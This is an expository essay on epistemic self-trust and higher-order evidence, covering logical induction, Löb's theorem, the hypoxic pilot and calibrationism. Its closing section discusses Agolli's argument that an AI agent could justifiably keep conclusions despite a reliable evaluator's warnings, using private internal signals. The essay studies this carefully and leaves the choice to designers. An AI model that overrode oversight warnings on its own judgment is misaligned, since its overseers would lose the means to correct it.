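Demski uses the idea of a virtuous epistemic process to try to say more about what the person is trusting. Suppose a radical probabilist has credences P1, P2 and P3 on three successive days. If she thinks hard tonight, she will have credences P4 tomorrow. If she takes a psychedelic pill, she will have different credences, Q4. She trusts P4 without knowing what it will be, because it continues a process of thought that she trusts. She doesn't trust Q4, because the pill interrupts that process.

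Q4 might be what another rational person would think tomorrow, after reasoning through Q1, Q2 and Q3. Demski notes that two people can both be rational by radical probabilist standards without trusting each other at all, although they will eventually agree on matters where they get good feedback. The sequence P1, P2, P3, Q4 can therefore be irrational even though every part of it comes from a rational sequence. This explains, better than the laws of probability can, what is wrong with a pill that swaps one coherent set of credences for another. It also allows a person to defer to a colleague who has thought about a problem for as long as she has, or even for less time.

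A reader asked Demski whether this follows from the axioms, and whether someone could have such a loose idea of virtue that she trusted whatever she would believe next. He admitted that it doesn't follow, and said he was giving what he considers the sensible interpretation of them.

If the martingale property applies to whatever a person will in fact believe, a woman who expects to take LSQ satisfies it by already being 0.99 confident that she can fly. If it applies only to the sequence of beliefs she trusts, she can dismiss what the drug will make her think. The axioms don't determine which sequence that is, and Demski thinks people usually can't specify their own. He says we believe that doing philosophy improves our opinions, but we don't know exactly which changes would continue our thinking and which would disrupt it.

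### Logical induction

The trusted sequence can be specified exactly for one kind of reasoner. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm, developed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs for longer.

Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow for learning of this kind. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, that fact follows from basic arithmetic, so the laws of probability require a person to be as certain of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. Nobody can be that certain without calculating the digit. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter paper by the same group, adds that under the traditional definition of a Dutch book, a bookmaker could exploit someone uncertain of the digit just by knowing it. The paper therefore weakens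 the definition by limiting what the bookmaker can compute.

The algorithm's credences work like prices in a stock market:

1. Each day, the reasoner sets a price for every mathematical sentence. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents represents a credence of 0.5.
2. A slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proven sentences. On day n, for example, the list might contain everything that has a proof of at most n characters from the Peano axioms, a standard set of axioms for arithmetic.
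3. Traders buy and sell shares at the day's prices. A trader is a program that decides what to trade on day n from the prices so far. It can run for longer each day, but its running time may grow no faster than some fixed power of n. Its orders must also vary continuously with the prices, so it can't switch from buying to selling at an exact price.
4. A trader's holdings have a range of possible values each day, depending on which unproven sentences turn out to be true. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but grow without any upper limit.

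A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that none of these traders can exploit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem-prover proves this sentence on day 10, the trader has never risked more than $5. From then on he gains 50 cents a day without end, so he exploits the market.

A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose a share of A costs 20 cents, a share of B costs 30 cents, and the axioms prove "A or B" without proving either one. Ten shares of each cost $5 in total and are worth at least $10 once "A or B" has been proved.

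This definition of exploitation is looser than that of a Dutch book, because the trader doesn't need a guaranteed profit on any particular set of bets. It covers a trader who buys when a credence is low and hopes to sell when it is high. He may get stuck with a worthless ticket, but he can lose only what he paid for it, and he gains without limit if the credence keeps swinging. The definition also covers poor calibration. Demski notes that if things a reasoner considers 0.8 likely happen nine times in ten, someone can bet on them at odds of 85 to 15 and profit in the long run.

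Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by constructing one. Their algorithm lists all the permitted traders, gives each a limited budget and combines them into one large trader, with less weight on those further down the list. On day n, it searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most $(1/2)ⁿ, so the trader's total gain never exceeds $1. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices.

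Demski distinguishes knowing a program from knowing its output. A reasoner may know every line of her own code and still have to run it to find out what she will think on day 1,000. Demski uses this distinction to reply to the objection that an algorithm is itself an update rule, so a bookmaker could predict its updates and the old argument for conditionalization would apply again.

The no-exploitation criterion implies that the price of every sentence eventually settles, and that these final prices are coherent. Logical inductors also learn patterns long before the theorem-prover confirms them. If an efficient program can write out a series of theorems, one per day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, even if the proofs are enormously long. If the digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the price on day n of "the nth digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents.

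### Why a logical inductor trusts its later prices

A definite program computes a logical inductor's prices, so mathematical sentences can describe those prices, and the inductor assigns prices to these sentences too. It therefore has credences about its own later credences.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove an approximate version of the martingale property. For any series of sentences that an efficient program can write out, one per day, the gap between the current price of the day's sentence and the price the reasoner expects it to have on some later day shrinks to zero over time. A lasting gap would let traders profit from the difference between the reasoner's current prices and its own forecasts, for example if it kept expecting its prices to rise.

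They also prove a result about trust in particular later credences. Very roughly,

P_now(A | P_later(A) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "is at least, apart from an error that vanishes over time". Suppose the reasoner currently thinks a sentence is unlikely. If it supposes that it will later be more than 0.95 confident of the sentence, its credence on that supposition will be at least about 0.95. So it expects to become confident of things because they are true. The formula closely resembles Total Trust, the principle that Dorst and colleagues found to be equivalent to letting someone else's credences settle your decisions.

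The formula is only approximate because exact self-trust leads to paradox. Let S be the sentence "On day 1,000, my credence in S will be below 0.5." The logician Kurt Gödel showed how to express self-referential sentences like this in arithmetic. If the reasoner's credence in S on day 1,000 will be 0.3, S is true, so on that supposition the reasoner should now be certain of S, but Reflection requires a credence of 0.3. If it will be 0.8, S is false, so on that supposition the reasoner should be certain that S is false, but Reflection requires 0.8. The principle gives the wrong answer for every credence the reasoner could have on day 1,000, although no drug or damage is involved.

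Garrabrant and colleagues show how a reasoner can cope with such sentences by imagining a friend with a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how confident you are that at 10 a.m. tomorrow you will be less than 80 per cent confident of this very claim. As 10 a.m. approaches, becoming surer of the claim gives you a reason to doubt it, and becoming less sure gives you a reason to believe it. Your confidence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below that figure.

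A logical inductor behaves the same way when it faces a long series of sentences like S, one for each day. Its prices for them approach 50 cents so closely that no permitted trader can reliably tell whether a price will be just above or just below it.

The self-trust theorem avoids the paradox by blurring the condition that the later credence is above p, so that a later credence only slightly above p counts as partly satisfying it. A logical inductor's credence in S is close to 0 if it supposes that its later credence in S will be *exactly* 0.5, but about 0.5 if it supposes that its later credence will be extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore trust its later credences in general and still expect to be more accurate than them on a sentence designed to make them inaccurate.

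### The limit that Löb's theorem sets

Self-trust is much harder for a reasoner who relies only on proof. Suppose she believes exactly what she can prove from the Peano axioms. To trust herself about a sentence A, she would want to prove "if A is provable, then A is true". But Martin Löb's 1955 theorem implies that she can prove this only if she can already prove A.

Löb's theorem follows from Gödel's discovery that a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Suppose she can prove "if A is provable, then A is true", and she adds not-A to her axioms. From the enlarged set, she can prove that the original axioms don't prove A. She can also prove that if they don't, adding not-A to them can't produce a contradiction. The enlarged set therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent, which means the original axioms already prove A.

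So she can't prove that her proofs are trustworthy in general. If A is "1 + 1 = 3", the sentence she needs is equivalent to "I will never prove 1 + 1 = 3", and she can't prove that unless her axioms are inconsistent. For the same reason, if her later self will be using the same axioms, she can't prove today that whatever she proves tomorrow will be true. She could adopt a stronger theory, such as standard set theory, which proves that the Peano axioms are consistent, but then she would have the same problem with set theory.

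A logical inductor that uses the Peano axioms doesn't prove them consistent either, but it learns to trust them from experience. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's credence on day n that no proof of length f(n) or less leads to a contradiction approaches 1 as n increases. But its credence that no proof of *any* length leads to a contradiction does not approach 1, because the axioms neither prove nor refute this. If set theory is consistent, the inductor learns to trust it in the same way.

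A program that assumed every theory was consistent until someone refuted it would do equally well on these tests. But a logical inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories long before anyone could find the contradictions, if an efficient program can list those theories. None of this conflicts with Löb's theorem, which limits what a reasoner can prove about itself but not how confident it can be.

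### What the theorems cover

The self-trust theorems are about the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues don't say by what day a logical inductor will trust itself, and they describe their algorithm as impractical. On any particular day, a logical inductor's prices may be badly wrong. They also prove that if someone changes the prices on any finite number of days, the resulting sequence is still a logical inductor. If a pill scrambled the prices for the first million days and then wore off completely, the full sequence of prices would still satisfy the no-exploitation criterion.

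Satisfying the criterion also doesn't make a reasoner worthy of another's trust. Demski disagreed with a reader who suggested that a virtuous process is just one that satisfies the criterion. Two logical inductors may never trust each other about sentences that their axioms can't settle, even if one has been running for far longer. If a pill replaced one inductor's prices with another's from some day onward, the new sequence would still satisfy the criterion, which doesn't depend on any finite number of days, but the original inductor might have no reason to trust the new prices.

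The theorems are also about a program as a mathematical object. When a logical inductor trusts its price for day 1,000, it trusts the number that the program yields for that day. Like a digit of π, this number is fixed whether or not any computer calculates it. A real computer might display a different number on day 1,000 because a cosmic ray had struck its memory or someone had rewritten its code. Demski notes that a logical inductor doesn't automatically trust whatever beliefs its own computer produces tomorrow. It would need evidence that the computer will still be running the program correctly, which the self-trust theorems don't provide.

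## Doubting the reasoning you are using now

Someone who suspects that an alteration has already happened can no longer plan for it with a clear mind. Elga (2008), in *Lucky to be rational*, gives the example of a pilot whose tricky calculations make her confident that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. She then notices that she is flying high enough to be at risk of hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair a person's reasoning while it still seems fine to them. Elga says that she should become much less confident in her calculations, even if the altitude has not affected her and her arithmetic is flawless.

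The altimeter reading is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about whether one's reasoning is reliable. It matters to the fuel question only because it affects how far the pilot can trust her calculation. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) assigns numbers to the case. The pilot knows that her gauges and maps support one of the two answers, enough fuel or too little, to degree 0.99. She concludes that she has enough, and the evidence does support that answer. She also knows that pilots who do such calculations at her altitude reach the correct conclusion only half the time. Philosophers disagree about whether her credence that she has enough fuel should then be 0.99, 0.5 or something in between.

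### Setting aside good reasons

Christensen's *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010) describes a similar case with a logic puzzle. You are told that all bulls are fierce and that Ferdinand is not a fierce bull, and you correctly conclude that Ferdinand is not a bull. The experimenters then reveal that your coffee contained a drug that makes 80 per cent of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time without noticing. Christensen thinks your confidence should drop sharply, even if you are among the 20 per cent the drug doesn't affect. If you doubt this, he suggests imagining that the answer was the dose for a critically ill patient, and asking whether you could prescribe it without having someone check it.

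Ordinary evidence against a belief works differently. Suppose a juror has strong evidence that a man called Jocko committed a murder. If she learns that Jocko has an identical twin who fits the same evidence, the evidence no longer singles out Jocko, and she can reason as she always does, with one more fact to consider. If she learns instead that someone gave her a drug that distorts people's judgment of explanations, the evidence still supports Jocko's guilt as strongly as before. In the Ferdinand puzzle, the facts even entail the answer, and no new information can change that. Christensen concludes that the drugged person must bracket her original reasons, setting them aside at least in part, even though they may be perfectly good.

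Whether this kind of doubt is warranted also depends on the person. A friend who knows about the drug but didn't drink the coffee can remain certain about Ferdinand, while you can't, even though you both have the same information.

Without bracketing, you could argue that the drug makes people get the puzzle wrong, that you got it right, and that you must therefore be immune. All of this might be true, but Christensen imagines videos of drugged subjects who argue the same way while defending absurd answers, and you have no independent way to tell yourself apart from them.

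The doubt even seems to conflict with conditionalization. Suppose a scientist thinks on Sunday that a certain experimental result would strongly support her hypothesis. Someone may put a judgment-distorting drug in her coffee on Monday morning, but the drug would not affect the experiment. So on Sunday she thinks the hypothesis is very likely, on the supposition that she will get the result and drink the drug. But if she learns on Monday that both have happened, she should not be confident of the hypothesis, because she can't trust her judgment of what the result supports. A faulty instrument creates no such conflict, because on Sunday she would already discount the result on the supposition that the instrument will be faulty.

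Christensen no longer treats this as a strict counterexample to conditionalization, because on Monday the scientist also learns what day it is. It is unclear how the rule applies to someone who loses or gains information about the time, as in the Sleeping Beauty case. But the scientist with the faulty instrument also learns what day it is, and learning this makes no difference in her case.

### Matching confidence to reliability

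Calibrationists hold that the pilot's credence should match how reliable she would expect reasoning done in her condition to be. Her evidence makes it 0.99 likely that she has enough fuel if she calculated correctly, and only 0.01 likely if she didn't. She thinks the two cases are equally probable, so her credence should be 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5. This is the earlier mixture formula for altered beliefs, applied to a belief she already has. For the Ferdinand puzzle, the same approach gives about 0.2. Christensen reports that some people find this figure obvious, others think you should remain fully confident, and others prefer something in between.

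However, a person's credence should not always match her reliability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* notes that she must also consider how common each answer is. Suppose the pilot nearly always fills the tank, so she was 0.9 confident of having enough fuel before she calculated. If hypoxia makes her calculation no better than a coin toss, whatever the right answer is, she should ignore the result and return to 0.9. A credence of 0.5 is right only if she began with even odds, which the rest of this section assumes.

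Sherrilyn Roush's recalibration rule applies to degrees of confidence as well as to definite answers. Under this rule, if a person has credence x in a claim, and learns that such claims are true with probability y when she has that credence in them, her new credence should be y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes Roush's example of an eyewitness who saw someone close up, and then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially under stress. If stressed witnesses who are 0.95 confident are right 70 per cent of the time, the witness should lower her credence to 0.70. The rule also requires underconfident witnesses to raise their credence.

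The witness shouldn't automatically apply the rule again to her new credence. Even if stressed witnesses who start out 0.70 confident are right only 60 per cent of the time, that figure describes uncorrected credences, and hers has already been corrected. To correct it further, she would need a record of how accurate corrected credences are.

Both rules depend on an estimate of reliability, and Christensen's Independence principle restricts what a person can use to make that estimate. Under this principle, she should assess a challenge to her reasoning without relying on that reasoning. The pilot may consider her altitude, how long the calculation was and how well other pilots have done, but not the fact that the gauges support her answer. The principle rules out the argument for being immune to the drug.

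It is hard to say exactly what she should set aside. If she had worked out that the plane could fly for a thousand years, the absurdity of the answer would be an excellent reason to think she was impaired, and she shouldn't ignore it just because it came from the calculation. Thomas Kelly objects that Independence also makes rationality too easy. Someone who botched the calculation could end up with the same 0.5 credence as someone who did it perfectly. Christensen replies that we can still criticize the first person for the earlier mistake, even if both now have the right credence.

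Independence could also lead to widespread scepticism, depending on how we state it. If people had to give up any belief they couldn't support on independent grounds, they would lose most of their moral beliefs, and perhaps their trust in their senses. Christensen and Katia Vavova prefer a version on which people should revise a belief only if they have good independent grounds for thinking they are mistaken. The pilot has such grounds, but merely being unable to prove that she isn't hypoxic wouldn't give someone such grounds.

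### Keeping the answer

Michael Titelbaum's right-reason view leads to the opposite verdict on the pilot. He argues that a rational person can't be mistaken about what rationality requires of her, although she may be unsure what situation she is in. On this view, if the gauges and maps support 0.99 confidence, a pilot who comes to believe they don't has made a mistake, however good the warning looked. She should remain confident that she has enough fuel and that her evidence supports this.

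Titelbaum argues from the premise that epistemic akrasia is always irrational. A person is epistemically akratic if she believes something while also believing that her evidence doesn't justify it. But this premise doesn't determine which of the two beliefs she should give up. Calibrationists can accept it and say the pilot should give up her confidence about the fuel. Titelbaum thinks she should give up her doubts about her reasoning if the warning is misleading.

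The obvious objection is that it is dogmatic to keep trusting your reasoning despite evidence that it may be impaired. A pilot who set off across the Pacific with passengers, having just learned that she was as likely to be wrong as right, would be irresponsible even if she arrived safely. Christensen adds that the problem arises even for someone who always reasons perfectly, since she could still get strong evidence that she has taken a mind-altering drug. That evidence would be misleading, but rational people often have to follow misleading evidence.

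The view also doesn't help the pilot. It implies that she should stay confident if she calculated correctly, but she is wondering whether she did. Schoenfield (2023) makes this point in *Meditations on Beliefs Formed Arbitrarily* about several views that let people keep a belief if they got things right. Such views might correctly describe which beliefs are rational but still not help a person in doubt.

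Level-splitters, including Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and Brian Weatherson, think the two kinds of evidence should affect different beliefs. On their view, the pilot should be 0.99 confident that she has enough fuel, because the gauges and maps support that confidence. She should also believe that her evidence may well not support it, because the altimeter reading supports that belief. She would then be akratic, but level-splitters don't think this is irrational.

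Sophie Horowitz points out an awkward consequence of this. Suppose the pilot does ten such calculations at the same altitude and is 0.99 confident of each answer. If the answers are independent, she should be about 0.90 confident that all ten are right. An impaired pilot who was right half the time would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting all ten right. So she could conclude that the altitude doesn't affect her without checking any of her answers. This is called bootstrapping, and it looks like the argument for being immune to the drug, spread over ten cases.

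But akrasia isn't always a mistake. In a case from Timothy Williamson, a woman glances at an unmarked clock whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. It points to 20 minutes past, but she can't tell this position from its neighbours. Suppose her credence should be 0.6 that it points to 20, and 0.2 each for 19 and 21. If it had pointed to 19 or 21, her credence in 20 should have been 0.2. So she expects the right credence in 20 to be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.44, although her own credence of 0.6 is right.

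Elga and Christensen both accept this verdict, though others deny that a person can rationally be so unsure of what her evidence supports. The case does little to justify the pilot's credence of 0.99. The woman's credence in 20 would be too high only if the hand pointed somewhere else, and her 0.6 already accounts for that possibility, but the pilot's 0.99 doesn't account for the possibility of a miscalculation.

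Lasonen-Aarnio has a stronger argument. Calibrationists accept that people should normally believe what their evidence entails, but they add an exception for people who have reason to doubt their own reasoning. Someone could also have reason to doubt that she was applying the exception correctly, so the exception needs its own exception. The series either goes on forever or stops at a rule that applies whatever doubts a person has. If calibrationists allow a rule of that sort, Lasonen-Aarnio asks why the original rule could not be one.

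Christensen doesn't rule out a single rule that lists the right response to every possible body of evidence, but he says it would hide the conflict between respecting the evidence and responding to doubts about oneself. He thinks both are genuine ideals, and that sometimes no one can satisfy both. Even if a credence of 0.5 is the best one for the pilot to have, she has had to disregard what her evidence supports, which he thinks is regrettable.

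### Believing that you are unreliable

If the pilot accepts calibrationism, she has to believe something unflattering about herself. Andy Egan and Adam Elga argue that rationality limits how unflattering such a belief can be. They call someone an anti-expert on a subject if her beliefs about it are highly inaccurate. Christensen (2007) reports their example in *Epistemic Self-Respect*. A geologist studies Professor Z's record, concludes that Z is an anti-expert in geology, and then discovers that she is Professor Z. According to Egan and Elga, she should change her geological opinions until she is no longer an anti-expert.

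Suppose someone is 0.8 confident that tomorrow will be sunny but thinks she is an optimist. Given that she is 0.8 confident, she thinks sun is only 0.6 likely. If she is 0.9 sure that her credence is 0.8, coherence requires her credence in sun to be between 0.54 (0.9 × 0.6) and 0.64 (0.54 + 0.1). Her actual credence is 0.8, so she is incoherent, because she has not allowed for her optimism as she thinks she should.

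Egan and Elga assume that a rational person is certain of her own credences. Christensen rejects this assumption. In his example, psychologists tell him that he, like many people, probably has a slight tendency to think he is the Messiah, amounting to a credence of about 0.0001. Supposing he does have this credence, he still puts the chance that he is the Messiah at less than one in a million. This is reasonable, and it is coherent because he doubts that he has that credence. He has to trust a present credence only to the extent that he is confident, and correct, that he has it.

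So the optimist can't just note her fault and keep her belief. Neither can a pilot who thinks that, if she is 0.99 confident she has enough fuel, the probability that she does is 0.5. A level-splitter avoids the incoherence by rejecting the 0.5 estimate. She thinks her calculation was unreliable, but still gives a probability of 0.99 to having enough fuel, given the gauge readings. The laws of probability permit this, so the objection to level-splitting has to rest on cases like bootstrapping.

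Some people may be unable to correct themselves. Christensen imagines someone who learns from a credible psychologist that she underestimates people with certain accents, that her attempts to compensate will fail, and that she can't stop forming such judgments. She could meet Egan and Elga's requirement by rejecting what the psychologist said, but believing that she is biased seems her most rational option, even if it leaves her incoherent.

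### An alteration that changes the standards

Elga thinks the pilot should doubt her conclusion because she may have violated her own standards of reasoning. Some alterations might change the standards instead. In one of his examples, Jill's parents tell her that they tossed a coin when she was an infant and gave her a treatment that makes arguments for God's existence seem more persuasive. Her twin brother Jack got the opposite treatment. Jill now believes in God and Jack doesn't.

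If the treatment makes Jill accept arguments that are bad by her own standards, she is in the same position as the pilot and should lower her confidence. But if it gave her different standards, which she applies perfectly, Elga argues that she has no special reason to doubt her conclusion and may think that she was lucky. If people could never reasonably stand by judgments that they attributed to a coin toss, then no reasonable person could ever find out that a coin toss had shaped her judgment. Elga finds it absurd that Jill would have to refuse to believe her parents even if they showed her the drugs, a video of the injection and an old newspaper report.

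Elga admits that "I got lucky" would be a bad response in other cases. If a coin toss last night decided whether scientists would put your brain in a vat and feed it your usual experiences, you should be seriously unsure whether they did. His explanation is that people can step back from their experiences and ask how reliable they are, as they do when they put on tinted glasses, but they can't step back from all of their judgment, because they would have nothing left to judge with.

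This limits how much a person can learn by checking her beliefs against her own standards. A drug that impairs her arithmetic gives her a reason for doubt, but a drug that neatly replaced her standards might not, even if she had excellent reasons to refuse it beforehand. Jill has never had other standards, but someone who took the pill last night may remember her old ones and can at least ask why she should prefer the new ones.

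### Who calculates the discount?

The pilot has to use her own mind to decide how far to distrust it. Elga sets this problem aside by assuming, for simplicity, that hypoxia doesn't affect how she reasons about the warning. Without that assumption, hypoxia could also have affected the calculation that gave her a credence of 0.5. She might have misremembered the figure for pilots' reliability or misunderstood what it implied. Any correction she makes for these mistakes could be wrong too.

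Further doubt won't necessarily change the number. Suppose the pilot thinks she may have made a mistake in reaching 0.5, and that the right figure is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.6. The average is still 0.5, so she has no reason to change it. But if she thinks that hypoxic pilots usually discount too little, she should discount more, and then ask whether she has discounted enough. These corrections may not get smaller, and she has no unaffected reasoning to check them with.

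In the most extreme case, she has reason to doubt all of her reasoning at once. This seems to call for complete scepticism, but she could reach that conclusion only by trusting some of that reasoning. Some philosophers infer that nobody can have reason to doubt everything. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that this is hard to accept, since doubt comes in degrees and it is unclear at what degree it would become impossible.

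The pilot could also doubt calibrationism itself. Suppose the drug impairs philosophical judgment, which she used to decide that people should calibrate. If she follows the rule, she becomes less confident in it and stops applying it. But her only reason for doubting it was that she had applied it, so she should now return to it, and the cycle repeats. Elga answers that rules this basic must be exempt from doubt. Christensen thinks the pilot should keep following the rule even if she rationally doubts it, though this means accepting some akrasia. Either reply provides the kind of stopping point Lasonen-Aarnio asked about.

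A calibrationist can still explain why the pilot shouldn't simply trust her fuel calculation. It has many steps, and she knows that people in her condition often get it wrong. The rule "Don't rely on long calculations at this altitude" is much easier to apply, and Elga recommends caution mainly about tricky matters. How reliable simple judgments remain when complicated ones fail is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between low oxygen and other alterations. If a drug made people dismiss warnings but left their arithmetic intact, the better advice would be to rely on the calculation rather than the simple judgment.

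### Rules made before take-off

The pilot can partly escape the problem by choosing a rule on the ground, while her mind is clear, for what to believe if she finds herself at high altitude. Schoenfield shows that which rule is best depends on whether we evaluate rules by what happens when people conform to them or by what happens when people adopt them and try to follow them. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the analogy of someone who is always late and has to leave the house at 10:30. Leaving at 10:30 is the best plan for her to follow, but "leave at 10" may be the best plan for her to make.

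As in the rain example, we can measure inaccuracy by squared distance from the truth. The steadfast rule is to believe what the gauges and maps support. A pilot who conforms to it will be 0.99 confident of the answer that is 0.99 likely to be true, so her expected inaccuracy is about 0.01. A credence of 0.5 has an inaccuracy of 0.25 whatever the truth is. If she could be sure of conforming to either rule, the steadfast one would be far better. Schoenfield derives this from Hilary Greaves and David Wallace's more general result that conditionalizing maximizes expected accuracy.

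But a pilot who *tries* to be steadfast will do the calculation wrong half the time, and will then be 0.99 confident of an answer that is 0.01 likely. Her expected inaccuracy is about 0.97 when she calculates wrongly and 0.01 when she calculates correctly. The average is 0.49, much worse than the 0.25 she would get by settling for 0.5. So calibrationism is the better plan to make, even though steadfastness would be more accurate if she could conform to it.

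Schoenfield denies that we can reject the steadfast rule simply because the pilot can't expect to succeed in following it. Sports fans, for example, may know that wishful thinking and fear of disappointment distort their predictions and that they can't help it, but their predictions are still irrational. She thinks the two ways of evaluating a plan explain why both answers about the pilot seem attractive.

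The result also depends on how we measure accuracy. If inaccuracy were the distance from the truth rather than its square, trying to be steadfast and settling for 0.5 would do equally well, each with an expected inaccuracy of 0.5. In her later essay, Schoenfield defends measures like the squared one, on which a person always expects her own credences to be more accurate than any others. She argues that these measures suit people who don't yet know what decisions they will use their beliefs for. On any such measure, someone who is 0.5 confident will prefer to stay there than to use a process that makes her more or less confident regardless of the truth.

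Horowitz objects that judging plans by their consequences allows some strange ones, such as eating a sandwich before reasoning. This is not much of a problem for a pilot, since her best plan may be to descend or put on an oxygen mask. But it suggests that the method identifies useful things to do, which may differ from what her evidence supports. Horowitz also notes that different people may need different plans, so the method might not support calibrationism for everyone.

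A rule made on the ground also has to survive the flight. Suppose the altitude leaves half of all pilots unaffected, so that they always calculate correctly, and makes the other half always get the answer wrong. The average inaccuracy then depends on who follows the calibrationist rule:

| Who follows the rule | Unaffected pilots | Impaired pilots | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.49 |
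| Everyone | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only unaffected pilots | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.61 |

If hypoxia makes pilots ignore the rule, having the rule is worse than having none, because unaffected pilots give up correct answers while impaired pilots carry on as before. With these numbers, and assuming that unaffected pilots always comply, the rule helps overall only if fewer than two thirds of the impaired pilots ignore it.

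So it matters how a rule takes effect. Ulysses relied on ropes instead of his own resolve. A pilot could put on her oxygen mask before she climbs, or let an instrument trigger the descent, so that her safety doesn't depend on her judgment at high altitude. These measures protect her actions better than her beliefs, since an impaired pilot whose plane descends automatically may still be wrongly sure that she has plenty of fuel.

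### When an agent might be right to resist a warning

The case for deferring to warnings assumes that people can't tell which ones are accurate. Lasonen-Aarnio relies on this assumption too. She thinks the pilot's belief about the fuel may remain justified, but she criticizes the disposition the pilot shows by keeping it. Someone who keeps her beliefs whatever the warnings will usually go wrong, because most warnings are right. Giving way only to accurate warnings would be better, but Lasonen-Aarnio says people can't normally do this, since they would have to be sensitive to errors they had failed to detect.

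Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, argues that this may not hold for AI agents. He imagines an agent that examines a software library and correctly concludes that the library has a security flaw. A very reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't identify an error. The part of the agent that judges whether its conclusions are justified, which Agolli calls its self-assessment, accepts the warning. He asks whether the agent should then have to withdraw the conclusion, and calls a rule requiring this a veto.

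Lasonen-Aarnio's assumption is natural for people because we suppose that if someone is sensitive to her own errors in any way, she can draw on this when she assesses her reasoning. In a language model, the process that decides whether to keep an answer might use information that the self-assessment can't. Agolli cites several findings that point in this direction:

- Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on a model's internal states to detect its wrong answers. On one set of questions, the classifier scored 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74.
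- Kumaran and colleagues (2025) found that a model's confidence, measured by the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer, predicted whether it would change the answer after contrary advice.
- Lindsey (2025) planted representations of known concepts inside models and asked them about their own states. The most capable models noticed on only about 20 per cent of trials, under the most favourable conditions.

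Agolli notes that the studies measured whether answers were correct, whereas his argument is about whether the reasoning was good, and bad reasoning can lead to a true answer. He also notes that no one has shown a model using such information to resist a credible warning while its self-assessment lacks access to that information. He claims only that an agent like this is possible.

In his worked example, an agent receives a warning about each of 1,000 conclusions. Of these warnings, 900 correctly flag bad reasoning and 100 mistakenly flag good reasoning. The agent gains a point for keeping a well-reasoned conclusion, loses a point for keeping a badly reasoned one, and scores nothing for giving one up. If it always defers to the warnings, it scores 0. If it always ignores them, it scores 100 − 900, or −800. So deferring is best for an agent that can't tell the correct warnings from the mistaken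 ones.

Now suppose that an internal signal is present in 95 per cent of the cases of good reasoning and 5 per cent of the cases of bad reasoning, and that the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It keeps 95 well-reasoned conclusions and 45 badly reasoned ones, for a score of 50. The self-assessment can't use this signal but has a weaker check of its own. Together they divide up the cases like this:

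| | Good reasoning | Bad reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, and the self-assessment approves | 38 | 1 |
| Kept, but the self-assessment rejects | 57 | 44 |
| Given up, though the self-assessment approves | 2 | 19 |
| Given up, and the self-assessment rejects | 3 | 836 |

A self-assessment can be right in most cases and still be a poor guide in the cases where following it would change the outcome. Here it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto would make a difference only in the 101 cases where the agent keeps a conclusion that the self-assessment rejects, and in 57 of those the self-assessment is wrong. Imposing the veto would therefore lower the score from 50 to 37.

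Bad reasoning is nine times as common as good reasoning among these conclusions, so following the signal is better than deferring only if the signal is more than nine times as likely to accompany good reasoning as bad. Here it is 19 times as likely. If it were present in 80 per cent of the good cases and 20 per cent of the bad ones, the agent would keep 80 well-reasoned conclusions and 180 badly reasoned ones. It would score −100, and deferring would again be better.

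Agolli still thinks the agent should use its self-assessment. Suppose the agent must report the conclusions it keeps, and reports are scored as before. It can first check a conclusion, which deducts 0.2 points, and drop it if the reasoning was bad. A disputed conclusion is worth about 0.13 points on average unchecked and 0.36 checked, while one that the self-assessment approves is worth about 0.95 unchecked and 0.77 checked. The agent therefore does best by keeping the disputed conclusions and checking only those before reporting them. On Agolli's view, a warning should prompt checking, and should force an agent to withdraw a conclusion only if there is evidence that such withdrawals improve its judgment in disputed cases.

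He also warns against training an agent to make its conclusions and self-assessment agree. Such training could improve its reasoning, but it could also just teach the agent to approve whatever conclusions it keeps. An auditing agent might insist that a company paid an invoice twice because two entries share an identifier, when identifiers in that ledger aren't unique. In its self-assessment, the agent correctly judges the conclusion to be unjustified. From the outside, this conflict looks the same as the one in the software flaw case, but here the agent should withdraw its conclusion.

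The argument is more useful to someone who designs an agent than to an agent in doubt. A designer can compare the agent's decisions with the facts and find out how well the signal works. The agent's self-assessment is made without the signal or this record, so the warning is as worrying as before. Agolli accepts that if the self-assessment were made with either one, it would usually support the agent's decision to keep the conclusion, and the akrasia would disappear. An alteration could also damage the signal. A pilot's feeling of confidence might be a good guide at sea level but useless at an altitude where hypoxia makes people feel more confident. The designer would therefore have to test the signal under the conditions that prompt the warnings.

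Checking helps only if the check doesn't depend on the reasoning in doubt. Agolli says that a check should inspect the disputed inference, not merely repeat the method that produced it. The pilot would gain little by redoing the sum at the same altitude, but she could radio the figures to someone on the ground, who has no reason to set aside their own reasoning.

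## What could link good reasoning to a physical mechanism

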